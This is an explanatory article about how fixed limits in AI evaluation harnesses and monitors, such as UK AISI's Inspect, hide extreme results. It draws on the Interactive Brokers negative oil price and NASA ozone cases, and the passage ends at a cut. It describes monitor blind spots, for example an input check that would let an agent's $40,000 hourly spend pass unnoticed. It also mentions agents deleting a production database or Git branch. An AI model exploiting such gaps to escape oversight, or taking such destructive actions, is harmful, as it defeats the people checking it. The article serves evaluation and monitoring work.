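# How fixed limits in AI safety tools can hide extreme outcomes

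## Where fixed limits enter AI safety tools

Developers and governments use software to test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Like nearly all software, these tools have fixed limits, such as a maximum answer length, a time limit per test, a largest number they can store, or a top score on a scale. Most results fall well within these limits. When a result exceeds one, the tool shortens, replaces or drops it, even though the most extreme results are often the most important in safety work.

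Until 30 August 2026, a fixed limit in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) open-source testing software, cut off unusually long answers from AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line). The limit was meant to keep tool outputs to a manageable size, but it also applied to the answers agents submitted. Inspect then scored the run as usual. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records the fix in one line.

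An *evaluation harness*, such as Inspect, is software that runs an AI model on a set of tasks, scores the results and reports a summary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term "evaluation framework" for much the same thing in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union. A *monitor* is software that watches a deployed AI system and raises an alert when a measured value crosses a threshold. Monitoring practice is less settled than evaluation practice, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods. A *risk dashboard* is a display or report that summarizes test and monitoring results for decision-makers.

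A *bound* is any fixed limit on the values an AI safety tool accepts, computes, stores or shows. Bounds can hide *tail outcomes*, which are rare results far from the usual range. These results can matter more than their frequency suggests because of their size. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) illustrates how much AI agent failures vary in severity with one that returns a result in the wrong format and another that deletes a production database.

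### From raw output to decision

A measurement goes through about seven stages before anyone acts on it. It starts as raw output, which is whatever the model writes or does during the test, and the limits at this stage are budgets. The examples in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* give an agent 15 minutes, 30 messages, about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or two dollars. A run that reaches its budget stops early without an error, and the harness scores whatever is there, nearly always as incorrect. Tight budgets can affect most of the responses in a test. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), fixed budgets cut off 65% of responses on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and 57% on the medical exam MedQA, and the grader typically gave these fragments a 0 or a 1, where a correct answer earned a 2. In a test of dangerous abilities, this kind of error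 makes a model look safer than it is. If the limit is 15 minutes, an agent that would have broken into a server in minute 20 is recorded as unable to do it.

An input check decides whether to accept a value. Designers set the accepted range from values they have seen before, and some trading software could not handle negative prices when oil fell below zero in April 2020. A check can also accept or reject whole test runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to prepare the records of AI tests for study, and one line of its sample code keeps only the runs with the status "complete". This is a normal way to clean data, but the paper also advises analysts to look at extreme scores and at runs that hit a token limit, which they can do only if the filter has kept those runs.

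Scoring reduces what happened to one of a fixed set of marks. Many agent tests have only two, pass and fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such a test gives the same mark to a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a line of a project's saved work). Later analysis can't distinguish the two failures unless somebody checks the logs. Computer arithmetic also limits scoring code. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the model's average penalty per token, and a standard floating-point number can't hold the exponential of anything much above 709. Until mid-September 2026, Inspect lost samples that exceeded this limit to an overflow error. It now records their perplexity as infinite, according to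 UK AISI.

Researchers then fit a curve or a distribution to the scores. The fitting program may search only a preset range, and if the best value lies outside it, the program usually returns the edge of the range. The fit also has no data beyond the hardest tasks in the test. This is the background to the 16-hour limit on the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete.

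The summary reduces many numbers to a few. A table that stops at the 99th percentile of 1,000 runs leaves out the ten worst. An average includes every run, but with pass/fail marks one disaster in 1,000 runs moves it by a tenth of a percentage point, the same amount as one formatting slip. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. This is good advice, but on a pass/fail scale the worst case is "fail", which could mean either a disaster or a formatting slip.

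A display's fixed limits include the ends of an axis, the top colour of a scale and the number of rows that fit. Infinite values cause problems here too, because JSON, the text format web pages commonly use to receive data, has no symbol for infinity. A fix in Inspect from 31 October 2026 concerns the log viewer's list, which receives infinite values in some scores as null, an empty value.

Fixed limits also enter at the final step, when someone makes a decision. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmark scores shape choices about release, funding and deployment. Such a choice often depends on a threshold, where a result just past the line counts the same as one a hundred times past it.

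### Clipping, truncation and censoring

Suppose an agent that handles refunds makes five mistakes, which cost 2, 3, 5, 8 and 400 dollars, and the tool that records them has an upper bound of 10 dollars. *Clipping* replaces a value beyond the bound with the bound, so the tool records the 400 as 10. *Truncation* drops the value from the data, which leaves four mistakes. *Censoring* records only that the value lies beyond the bound, so the 400 becomes "more than 10".

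| Treatment | Data afterwards | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 5, 8, 400 | 83.6 | 5 | 400 |
| Clipping | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 | 5.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Truncation | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Censoring | 2, 3, 5, 8, "more than 10" | more than 5.6 | 5 | more than 10 |

The true mean is about 15 times the clipped mean and more than 18 times the truncated mean. The clipped and truncated rows would be the same if the fifth mistake had cost $11 or $4 million.

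Inspect had a neat case of clipping until 25 October 2026. When an agent operating a computer tried to click outside the screen, the tool clicked at the screen's edge; it now rejects the click. For truncation there is *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles whose harness allows 600 seconds per call. Models run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so their accuracy on the remaining answers comes out too high, and the more often a slow model times out, the larger the error. (Programmers also say "truncated" of a text that has lost its end. In the statistical sense such a text is closer to clipped, since its length now equals the limit.)

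Censored data differs from clipped data only in that values recorded at the limit are flagged. A flag on a 10 keeps readers from taking it as exact, though it doesn't recover the original 400. The median is still exactly 5, one in five values is still known to be beyond the limit, and the mean is at least 5.6. Statisticians have long had methods for such data, and an analyst who assumes a shape for the distribution can also estimate the mean. In a maximum-likelihood fit, each exact value *x* contributes its probability density *f*(*x*), while the flagged value contributes the probability of a value above 10, which is 1 − *F*(10), where *F*(10) is the probability of a value of 10 or less. If the costs follow an exponential distribution, the estimated mean is the sum of the recorded values divided by the number of exact ones, 28/4 = 7. Without the flag, the same fit gives 28/5 = 5.6. Both estimates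 are far below the actual mean of 83.6, because an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 gives practically no chance to a value like 400.

Without a flag, a value cut off at the limit looks the same as a real reading at the limit. Fixed categories can also hide what happened. One of the graders in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a study of programs that AI models wrote for hard computing problems, recorded only correctness, elapsed time and timeouts, so it counted crashed programs as wrong answers. The researchers reran a random sample of 300 "wrong answers" and found 170 crashes, 128 answers that were actually wrong and 2 programs that were just slow. A monitor on a live system often can't repeat a run to check for such errors.

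Recording why an answer failed takes little work. Since 25 September 2026, several of Inspect's scorers have labelled empty answers with the reason "no_response" without changing the score. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) counts wrong answers, refusals, answers that reached the output limit and harness errors separately. The distinction is especially important there because the main score requires 16 successes in a row on a family of questions, so a single cut-off answer lowers the score for the whole family. The paper therefore also reports how much the score would change if every failure without an answer counted as correct.

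### Losses that leave no trace

A loss is silent when the tool raises no error, writes nothing in the log and still reports a plausible number. Inspect lost the sample when a huge perplexity caused an overflow, but it raised an error. When its mathematics scorer couldn't read the reference answer, it silently left the sample out of the metrics. Its multiple-choice scorer silently marked samples with no answer options as incorrect. In September 2026, UK AISI changed both scorers to raise an error in these cases.

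In a larger example from public health, Public Health England loaded positive COVID-19 tests into its dashboards in autumn 2020 from data files, some of which exceeded a maximum size. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the resulting loss at 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. On 2 October the government's dashboard showed 6,968 new cases and omitted another 4,786, about two in five, according to Times and Star's *Glitch meant almost 16,000 Covid-19 cases went unreported*. Staff would have noticed a zero within minutes, but 6,968 was a plausible daily total. Most of the missing cases fell in the last days of the period, as one would expect, because the files grew with the epidemic and became more likely to exceed the limit. The records also failed to reach the contact-tracing system, and *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*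 describes the resulting delay in tracing as a possible cause of further infections.

### Why the limits are there

There are still good reasons to set bounds. Sensors fail and people mistype, so a rating of 55 on a ten-point scale should be checked before it goes into an average. Limits also help control costs. UK AISI recommends them because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, or start a command that never returns. Tool outputs need a cap because an oversized one stays in the conversation. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* explains that the model receives it again with every later request, at full token cost.

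Other limits keep the test from crashing. Before September 2026, an agent that called a tool with arguments nested more than about 254 levels deep could crash Inspect's logging and abort the whole run. Inspect now rejects arguments nested more than 100 levels deep and returns an error that the model can read.

A limit on what a program processes need not destroy any data. Pydantic's software has a mode that stores the full output elsewhere and gives the model a preview and a way to read the rest. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text on the ozone hole, describes how NASA researchers programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range because a satellite was collecting more data than they could keep up with. The computer skipped the very low ozone values, but they remained in the full record, where the scientists found them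 after Joe Farman reported the same lows.

Fixed limits can also exaggerate a risk. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had AI models run the four companies in a simulated supply chain and counted how often they broke the rules. At first, when a call to a model failed, the environment entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the second round of games, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke the rules once in 288 decisions, and seven of its calls failed because it had used up its 12,000-token limit on hidden reasoning before writing an answer. The original method would have counted eight violations. Amar now counts failed calls separately.

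The direction of the error depends on a convention that somebody chose, often for a good local reason. *QuickScope* (2026) presents a method for finding the questions that a model gets wrong most often. It allows 120 seconds per request and counts timeouts and unreadable answers as correct so that the search doesn't focus on them. That is sensible for the search, but accuracy figures taken from the same records would count the model as right when it had produced nothing readable, which happened 9% of the time for GPT-5 mini on one benchmark.

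## Input checks that reject extreme values as errors

An input check, or plausibility check, usually tests whether a value is the right type (a number rather than a word, for example), has a possible sign, lies within a set range, and hasn't changed too much since the last reading. Each of these tests catches common faults but can also reject a correct value.

| Test | A fault it catches | A true value it can reject |
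|---|---|---|
| Type | The word "error" in a column of costs | The entry "more than 10" from a censored record |
| Sign | A test run of minus 40 seconds, after someone reset the clock | An oil price below zero |
| Range | A rating of 55 on a ten-point scale | An ozone reading lower than any before it |
| Change | A sensor that jumps to 9999 when its cable comes loose | A price that falls by $55.90 in a day |

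A check can accept a faulty reading or reject a true extreme. Narrowing the accepted range lets in fewer faults but rejects more true extremes. A badly designed set of rules can make both errors. According to the abstract of a 2019 paper, users of SAGE II, a satellite instrument that measured ozone, had several ad hoc screening rules, some in conflict, which removed too much valuable data or missed outliers. The abstract appears on Deep South Challenge's *Adaptation Planning*, a New Zealand climate research page.

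The change test can also get stuck if the program compares each new value with the last one it accepted. Suppose a price feed allows moves of up to $10 and the last accepted price is $18. A true price of minus $37 fails the test. The next true price, minus $36, fails too, because the program still compares it with $18. The feed rejects every price until one falls within $10 of $18 or somebody resets it. Some designers accept a new level once several readings in a row agree, since random faults rarely repeat, though a broken sensor can keep sending the same wrong number.

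Extreme values are usually faults, so it is easy to overlook the cost of rejecting the few that are real. Suppose a monitor receives 1,001 out-of-range readings in a year, 1,000 from faults and one from a real incident. A check that rejects them all is right 99.9% of the time. But if investigating a reading takes $10 of staff time and missing the incident costs $100,000, then rejecting every reading costs $100,000, while investigating every reading costs $10,010. Investigating a reading is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing a real incident, exceeds the cost of investigating. In this example, the expected cost of rejecting a reading is about $100, compared with $10 to investigate it.

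### Ranges set from past data

An input check that accepts only values between the lowest and highest on record will reject the value from any event that sets a new record.

A range set by the lowest and highest past readings will also often reject true readings when nothing about the world has changed. Take *n* past readings and *n* future ones, all independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. The lowest of the 2*n* readings is equally likely to be in either half, so there is an even chance of a new record low. The chance that the past half contains both the lowest and the highest reading is *n*/2*n* × (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), which is just under a quarter. The chance that the check will reject at least one of the *n* future readings is therefore slightly above three quarters.

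A safety margin lowers these odds, but its width is a guess about values nobody has seen yet. The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past, which is a poor assumption for AI agents. If last year's agents never ran more than 400 commands on a task, a designer might treat a count of 3,000 as a logging error, even though this year's agent may really have run that many.

Once an input check has rejected extreme values for several years, the cleaned record contains nothing beyond the limit. Anyone who uses that record to judge whether the limit is reasonable will conclude that it is.

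### Interactive Brokers and the price below zero

An oil futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell oil at a set price in a later month. A trader who has bought one, and so gains when the price rises, holds a long position. On 20 April 2020 the May contract for West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark crude, had one day left before it expired. Its price fell below zero for the first time, which meant that holders were paying others to take the contracts off their hands. It settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, a fall of $55.90 in one day according to Skinner (2020), in *As US Oil Prices Turn Negative, How Did Brokers Respond?*

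Interactive Brokers, a brokerage in Connecticut, used software that treated the negative prices as errors. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its customers held no benchmark contracts that day because the firm didn't let them keep those contracts so close to expiry. But they held two related contracts, one on the New York Mercantile Exchange and one on the Intercontinental Exchange in Europe, which settle in cash at the benchmark's price.

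By then it was public knowledge that the price could go negative. CME Group, which owns the New York exchange, had issued notices about it on 3, 8 and 15 April. The notice of 8 April dealt with options, whose usual pricing formulas can't take a negative price, and the notice of 15 April offered firms a system for testing negative futures prices. Interactive Brokers had started changing its code and testing the changes. But each product in its system had a setting that determined whether negative prices were allowed, and on 20 April nobody had yet switched that setting for crude oil.

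The part of the system that distributed market prices, called Ticker Farm, therefore rejected every price below zero. This single check affected almost everything downstream. Customers' screens didn't show the negative prices. Customers couldn't place an order with a negative price limit, and once the price was below zero they couldn't enter orders to sell what they held. (The CFTC notes some exceptions: a few market orders may have gone in, and some purchases went through at negative prices.)

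The firm's credit system received no negative prices either, so it overvalued the accounts of everyone with a long position. Suppose a customer had $20,000 and one contract for 1,000 barrels, bought at $10 a barrel. If the last price to reach the credit system was one cent, the system would put the loss at $9,990 and the account at $10,010. At the settlement price, the loss was $47,630, which left the account $27,630 in debt. Interactive Brokers normally sells a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covers them. On 20 April, the system did not try to sell positions in accounts that fell short of funds only at negative prices.

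Reviewing the day's trades, the firm found a separate fault in how it calculated margin, the money a customer must have available to open a position. For the contract on the Intercontinental Exchange, the system required the lesser of two amounts: the contract's full value at the current price, or the firm's own margin for the day, $8,462.50. For a contract of 1,000 barrels at a price of *P* dollars, the required margin was

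min(1,000 × *P*, 8,462.50).

The cap had no effect above $8.46 a barrel, but below that the requirement fell with the price. The last column of the table shows how many contracts a customer with $84,625, enough for ten at the normal margin, could open under this rule.

| Price per barrel | Value of the contract | Margin required | Contracts for $84,625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $20,000 | $8,462.50 | 10 |
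| $10.00 | $10,000 | $8,462.50 | 10 |
| $5.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 16 |
| $2.82 | $2,820 | $2,820 | 30 |
| $1.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 84 |
| $0.10 | $100 | $100 | 846 |
| $0.01 | $10 | $10 | 8,462 |

The CFTC found that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal margin would have allowed. Under the formula, this factor reaches three at about $2.82 a barrel and grows without limit as the price approaches zero. A customer with $84,625 in funds who bought 84 contracts at $1 would have lost about $3.2 million at settlement.

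The cap makes sense if a price can't go below zero, because the buyer of a contract worth $1,000 can then lose at most $1,000. The price feed was built on the same assumption. The two faults were in different parts of the system, but the same event triggered both. Each made the other worse, because the cap let customers take on more contracts just as the feed was about to stop them from selling.

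Bloomberg News' *Oil crash busted a broker's computers and inflicted huge losses* (2020) describes what happened to one customer, Syed Shah, a day trader near Toronto. He started the day with $77,000 in his account and bought 26 contracts as the price of oil fell from $3.30 to 50 cents. He tried to place an order at a negative price, and the system rejected it, which strengthened his belief that oil couldn't go below zero. At 2:11 pm his screen showed a price of one cent, and he bought 212 contracts. The true price was then about minus $3.70. The firm required only about $30 of margin per contract, compared with the $10 that the formula gives at one cent and the $6,930 that the Intercontinental Exchange would have required. At the firm's normal margin, his $77,000 would have covered nine contracts. A fall from one cent to minus $37.63 loses just under $8 million on 212 contracts, and by midnight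 he owed $9 million.

Shah's rejected order shows that an input check can mislead people as well as programs. He drew a conclusion about the oil market from a refusal that reflected only the broker's settings.

Interactive Brokers told the CFTC that it had compensated 272 customers for losses of more than $82.57 million, an average of about $304,000 each. The payments covered the part of each loss that came from prices below zero, for customers who held their contracts until settlement and had logged in while prices were negative, between 2:08 and 2:30 pm. The CFTC found that the firm had failed to supervise its systems diligently. It ordered restitution of the same amount, which the firm had already paid, and a penalty of $1.75 million, reduced because the firm had cooperated.

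Thomas Peterffy, the firm's founder, accepted blame but offered two defences to Bloomberg News. He argued that few people were trading once prices turned negative, so customers might not have found buyers even with working software. This is plausible, so the $82.57 million is an upper estimate of what the rejected prices cost. The argument doesn't apply to the margin cap, because without the cap Shah and others couldn't have opened their contracts and wouldn't have needed buyers. Peterffy also said that five days, including a weekend, was too short a time to change a complex system. That counts from the notice of 15 April, but the first notice came 17 days before the crash, and afterwards the firm needed only two days to get negative prices and orders working well enough.

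The firm knew the range was wrong, but that didn't protect customers while the old range stayed in force. It could have protected them before the new code was finished by refusing new positions in contracts that were about to expire. It later introduced such a rule for a contract's last five trading days, which would have prevented anyone from opening a position in the May contract on 20 April.

### What NASA's software did with the ozone hole

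British scientists on the ground published the discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985, although satellites had measured ozone over Antarctica since 1970. According to the popular explanation, NASA's software had deleted the low readings as errors, and NASA found out only when it rechecked its data. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard a version in which modern statistical methods had suppressed the readings. He asked colleagues for evidence, but nobody had any, so he wrote to NASA and published the answer in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (The IMS Bulletin, 1990).

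Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the ozone data, wrote that the software was built so that "data are never just thrown out". The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bad because of encoding errors, transmission errors or effects in the instrument. The software flagged suspicious values and kept them. One rule flagged any ozone amount below 180 Dobson units. Dobson units are the standard measure of ozone overhead, and 100 units correspond to a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. McPeters thought the 180-unit limit was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

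The limit also had a technical reason, which *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software calculated how much ozone would produce that light. The calculation depended on 21 standard profiles of how ozone is spread over different heights, with totals from 200 to 650 units. Far outside that range it was unreliable, so an ozone figure of 150 was doubtful even if the light measurement was perfect.

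Computers were slow and the data arrived on physical media, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 readings until the summer of 1984. The number of flags for low ozone suddenly jumped. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the anomaly within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was far past its one-year design life. They ruled that out and looked for a ground measurement. The only one available, from the South Pole station, showed about 300 units, an ordinary value and nearly twice the satellite's. That measurement was wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew the data.

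The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) that the satellite's readings were normal for the rest of the world, which still pointed towards a real change. In October 1984, new data came directly from the South Pole and agreed with the satellite. Pawan Bhartia recalls in an interview, *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012), that by December the team had a "high degree of confidence", and it submitted a summary to a conference in Prague. Bhartia presented the first map there in August 1985, three months after the British paper.

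These accounts come from people defending their own work, and they were written years later. Joe Farman, who led the British research, gave a less favorable account in an oral history that a reader quotes below Gavin's article. He said that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that no one was looking, because someone had forgotten to make the program report how much it had set aside. Farman also thought that NASA knew of the British results by about January 1985. Even if he was right, NASA's summary came first. The summary survives, and its title refers to anomalously small ozone densities in October 1983 and 1984. Farman and the NASA scientists agree that NASA kept the values, but they disagree about how closely anyone watched the flags.

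The popular story has nevertheless lasted. The Lawrence Hall of Science text and NASA's own web page *New pole hole* both repeat the part about NASA finding out late. McPeters traced the story to a colleague who gave a wrong answer on a television programme. The story is partly true, since the software did treat the readings as suspect and they stayed out of the regular results until the team reprocessed them.

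That reprocessing was possible only because the software had stored the light measurements as well as the accepted ozone values. The team had no profiles for very low ozone, so it extended the existing ones in a straight line. For example, it could take the 200-unit profile and subtract, at each height, the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles, which gives a total of 200 − (250 − 200) = 150 units. Bhartia and McPeters report that these profiles had the wrong shape at some heights but that the resulting maps were close to later, corrected ones.

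In the winter of 1978 Thomas Kleespies, a young programmer on the same team, plotted where the software had failed to calculate ozone from satellite data of 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure was a value below a lower limit, which he remembers as 200 units. The failures clustered over Antarctica. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that the senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. He regards the plot as an early sign of ozone loss. That is doubtful, because Bhartia saw only hints of the hole in the data for 1981, and the low values of the early 1970s may have been measurement errors. Still, the cluster deserved investigation, and no one was responsible for investigating it.

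### Rejecting, flagging and quarantining

Interactive Brokers' software rejected suspect values, and NASA's flagged them. A tool can also quarantine a suspect value by storing it, keeping it out of automatic calculations and queuing it for someone to review.

| Option | What the tool keeps | What the next program receives | How an extreme can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing, or a line in an error log | No value, or the last accepted one | Nobody reads the log |
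| Flag | The value and a mark | The value and the mark | Later programs skip marked values |
| Quarantine | The value and its raw data | A notice that a value awaits review | The queue grows faster than people can clear it |

Rejecting a value as an error makes sense when the value is impossible, such as a probability of 1.4 or a test that ended before it began. Rejecting values that are merely unlikely is dangerous, especially in a monitor. Suppose a monitor tracks how much an AI agent spends per hour. It raises an alert above $500, and its input check rejects anything above $1,000 as a fault. Spending $700 in an hour triggers the alert, but spending $40,000 doesn't, and if the monitor replaces the rejected value with the last accepted one, the dashboard may show $35. Interactive Brokers' automatic selling had a similar gap, since it could respond to a price falling to one cent but not to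 one falling below zero.

Flagging avoids this only if the alert rule also includes flagged values. Many analysts filter them out at the first step, as the sample code does when it keeps only "complete" test runs. Counting the flags guards against this, and Farman complained about the lack of such a count. The count should be broken down by group. Suppose a satellite makes 50 million measurements a year and normally flags 50,000 of them, or one in 1,000. A region with 2% of the measurements would normally have 1,000 flags. If 5,000 true extremes occur there, the worldwide count rises by only a tenth, which could be mistaken for an ordinary bad year, but the region's count rises from 1,000 to 6,000. In an AI evaluation, the natural groups are the model, the task and the software version. If one model gives out-of-range values on one task and all other values are normal, a general fault is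 harder to blame, just as normal ozone readings elsewhere were evidence that the satellite worked.

Quarantine takes the most work because someone has to review the readings. NASA's scientists did this after the Tonga volcano erupted in January 2022, when water vapour readings from another satellite went far beyond anything they were used to. According to NASA's *Tonga Eruption Blasted Unprecedented Amount of Water Into Stratosphere*, the team inspected all the measurements in the plume to make sure they could trust them. The readings proved trustworthy, and they showed that the eruption had sent up nearly four times as much water vapour as scientists estimate Mount Pinatubo did in 1991.

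A reviewer will usually want a second source, but the second source can be wrong, as the South Pole readings were. If NASA had deleted every value that a second source contradicted, an operator's mistake would have led it to delete the readings that showed the ozone hole. A contradiction is a reason to keep the value in quarantine and check both sources.

A live system also needs a safe action to take while an extreme value is under review. NASA could spend months reviewing its flags because a late scientific result was still useful. But the oil price was negative for only 22 minutes before settlement, too short for a committee to review it, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A broker can stop accepting new positions. Skinner reports that Admiral Markets, another broker, announced such a plan two days after the crash. It would accept no new orders below $5 a barrel, and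 at zero it would stop quoting prices and close all positions. Interactive Brokers also had a limit at zero, but Admiral Markets told customers in advance what would happen there. Operators can pause an AI agent, or withdraw its permission to spend money or change files, until someone has looked at the reading.

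## Run limits and unreadable answers in evaluation harnesses

An AI test can end without a usable result because the agent ran out of tokens, a tool crashed, the model refused the task, or the scoring software couldn't find an answer in the text. The evaluation harness can then count the run as a failure, drop it, repeat it or stop the evaluation. These options give different success rates, and in practice the default settings often determine which one is used.

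### Default settings in two common harnesses

Inspect's scoring code can return a verdict on the model, raise an error or mark the run as unscored. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that only verdicts count towards the success rate. Suppose one run is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in a scoring error, and one gets an unreadable reply from a judge model (an AI model that grades answers). If the evaluation continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2.

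| What goes wrong | What Inspect does by default | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The run reaches a time, token, message, turn or cost limit | Ends the run and scores whatever is there | Nearly always a failure |
| A crash raises an error | Stops the whole evaluation | No final rate |
| The model refuses | Continues and scores what the agent produced | Usually a failure |
| The answer isn't in the required format | Marks it incorrect | A failure |
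| The judge's verdict isn't in the required format | Marks the run as unscored, without asking again | The run drops out |

Inspect applies a token or time limit only if the test's designer sets one. By default, the token limit counts what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads the conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, *n* steps use 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens. A limit of 500,000 tokens is then reached during the 22nd step, and a limit of 5 million during the 71st, so a limit ten times larger allows only about three times as many steps. Designers can avoid this by counting only output tokens. Time limits include time spent waiting for an overloaded model provider, so the same model can score lower on a busy day. Inspect also offers a "working limit", which excludes most of this waiting.

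Stopping at the first error is a cautious default because nobody will mistake an aborted evaluation for a finished one. But it is impractical for a test with thousands of long runs. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes several alternatives. With fail_on_error=0.1, Inspect tolerates errors in up to 10% of runs, leaves those runs out of the score and prints a warning. With score_on_error, it scores whatever the agent had done before the crash. If the third run in the example above had crashed while the agent was working, and its partial work had scored as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

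Inspect can also retry runs that end in an error, but doesn't by default. Retrying is fair if errors occur at random, as most network failures do. UK AISI warns that retrying can distort the results if a bug affects only certain inputs, because those inputs get extra attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, fails in 30% and crashes in 40%, and crashes only after a mistake that would have made it fail anyway, so its true success rate is 30%. One retry, with a second crash counted as a failure, raises the reported rate to 30% + 40% × 30% = 42%. Unlimited retries raise it to 50%.

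The whole evaluation program can crash, for example when the computer runs out of memory. By default, Inspect marks the unfinished runs as errors and runs them again on a later retry. If a few runs hang every time, the retries can repeat forever, so an operator can choose to record those runs as final errors instead. The log can then get the status "success", and a reader who checks only the status won't learn that some runs never finished.

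A refusal is not an error by default. Scoring it as a failure in a test of dangerous abilities confuses unwillingness with inability, and the score is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who gets around its refusals. UK AISI found refusals when it reviewed the transcripts of 6,390 test runs, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists them among the quality issues, along with faults in tool use.

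Inspect marks a tested model's unreadable answer as incorrect, because the model is responsible for following the format. If a judge model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect drops the run instead, because the judge is part of the measuring equipment. This distinction is sensible, but dropping runs is harmless only if judges return unreadable verdicts at the same rate for successes and failures. If Inspect's mathematics scorer takes too long to compare an answer with the reference, it marks the answer incorrect and records no reason, according to UK AISI's *Scorers*.

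Some designers use a panel of judges. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade then needs votes from more than half the panel, and an unreadable verdict doesn't lower the number of votes needed. On a panel of three with one unreadable verdict, the other two must agree or the run stays unscored.

Repeated runs can hide missing verdicts. By default, Inspect averages the runs of each task before it counts how many tasks have a score. If one of a task's five runs has a "correct" verdict and the other four have unreadable verdicts, the task's average is 1.0 and Inspect counts it as scored. The true success rate on those five runs could be from 20% to 100%.

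The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is commonly used for question-and-answer benchmarks. It passes each response through filters that extract the answer. One example in EleutherAI's *Filters*, written for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. Filters return something for every question, so a question with no readable answer stays in the total. EleutherAI's sample metric gives 1.0 to a response that equals the reference answer and 0.0 to everything else. With this filter, a model that writes "so she has 42 left" would get zero even if 42 is right. A refusal would also get zero, as would a response that reached the maximum length (max_gen_toks) before giving the answer. For models accessed over a network, the harness retries failed requests up to the limit set by max_retries.

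### The range that missing results allow

Suppose a developer tests a model 200 times on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a server. The model succeeds in 30 runs, fails in 150 and reaches the token limit in 20. The developer has promised to add safeguards if the success rate is 20% or more.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30/200 = 15% | Pass |
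| Drop them | 30/180 = 16.7% | Pass |
| Allow for every possible outcome | 30/200 to 50/200, or 15% to 25% | Undecided |

With Inspect's defaults, the developer would nearly always get 15%. If a judge had instead returned unreadable verdicts for the 20 runs, the same defaults would give 16.7%.

Counting the 20 runs as failures assumes that none would have succeeded with more tokens. Dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 180, which would mean about 3.3 successes. The data support neither assumption. If *n* runs include *s* successes and *m* runs with no result, the lowest possible success rate is *s*/*n* and the highest is (*s* + *m*)/*n*. The gap between them is *m*/*n*, so more runs don't narrow it if the same share of them reach the limit.

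The range of 15% to 25% is wide, but it shows that the decision depends on the unfinished runs. To reach 20%, or 40 successes, 10 of the 20 unfinished runs would have had to succeed, a success rate three times that of the finished runs. Someone can read the transcripts to judge how likely that is. If the agents were repeating a command that had already failed, it is unlikely. If they had got into the server and were looking for the right file, those runs could plausibly have succeeded, and the model probably shouldn't pass.

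The developer can also let the 20 runs continue with a larger budget, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole test. The developer will have an answer as soon as 10 of them succeed or 11 fail, since 11 failures leave at most 39 successes in total. Each agent should continue from where it stopped, because starting over would give these runs a second attempt that the 150 failed runs didn't get.

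Chance adds further uncertainty. With 200 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a measured rate of 15% and about 6 for a rate of 25%, so the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. Inspect's logs record the token limit and the tokens used in each run, so anyone who has them can work out this range, which isn't possible from the published figure of 15% alone.

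### How much grading errors change scores

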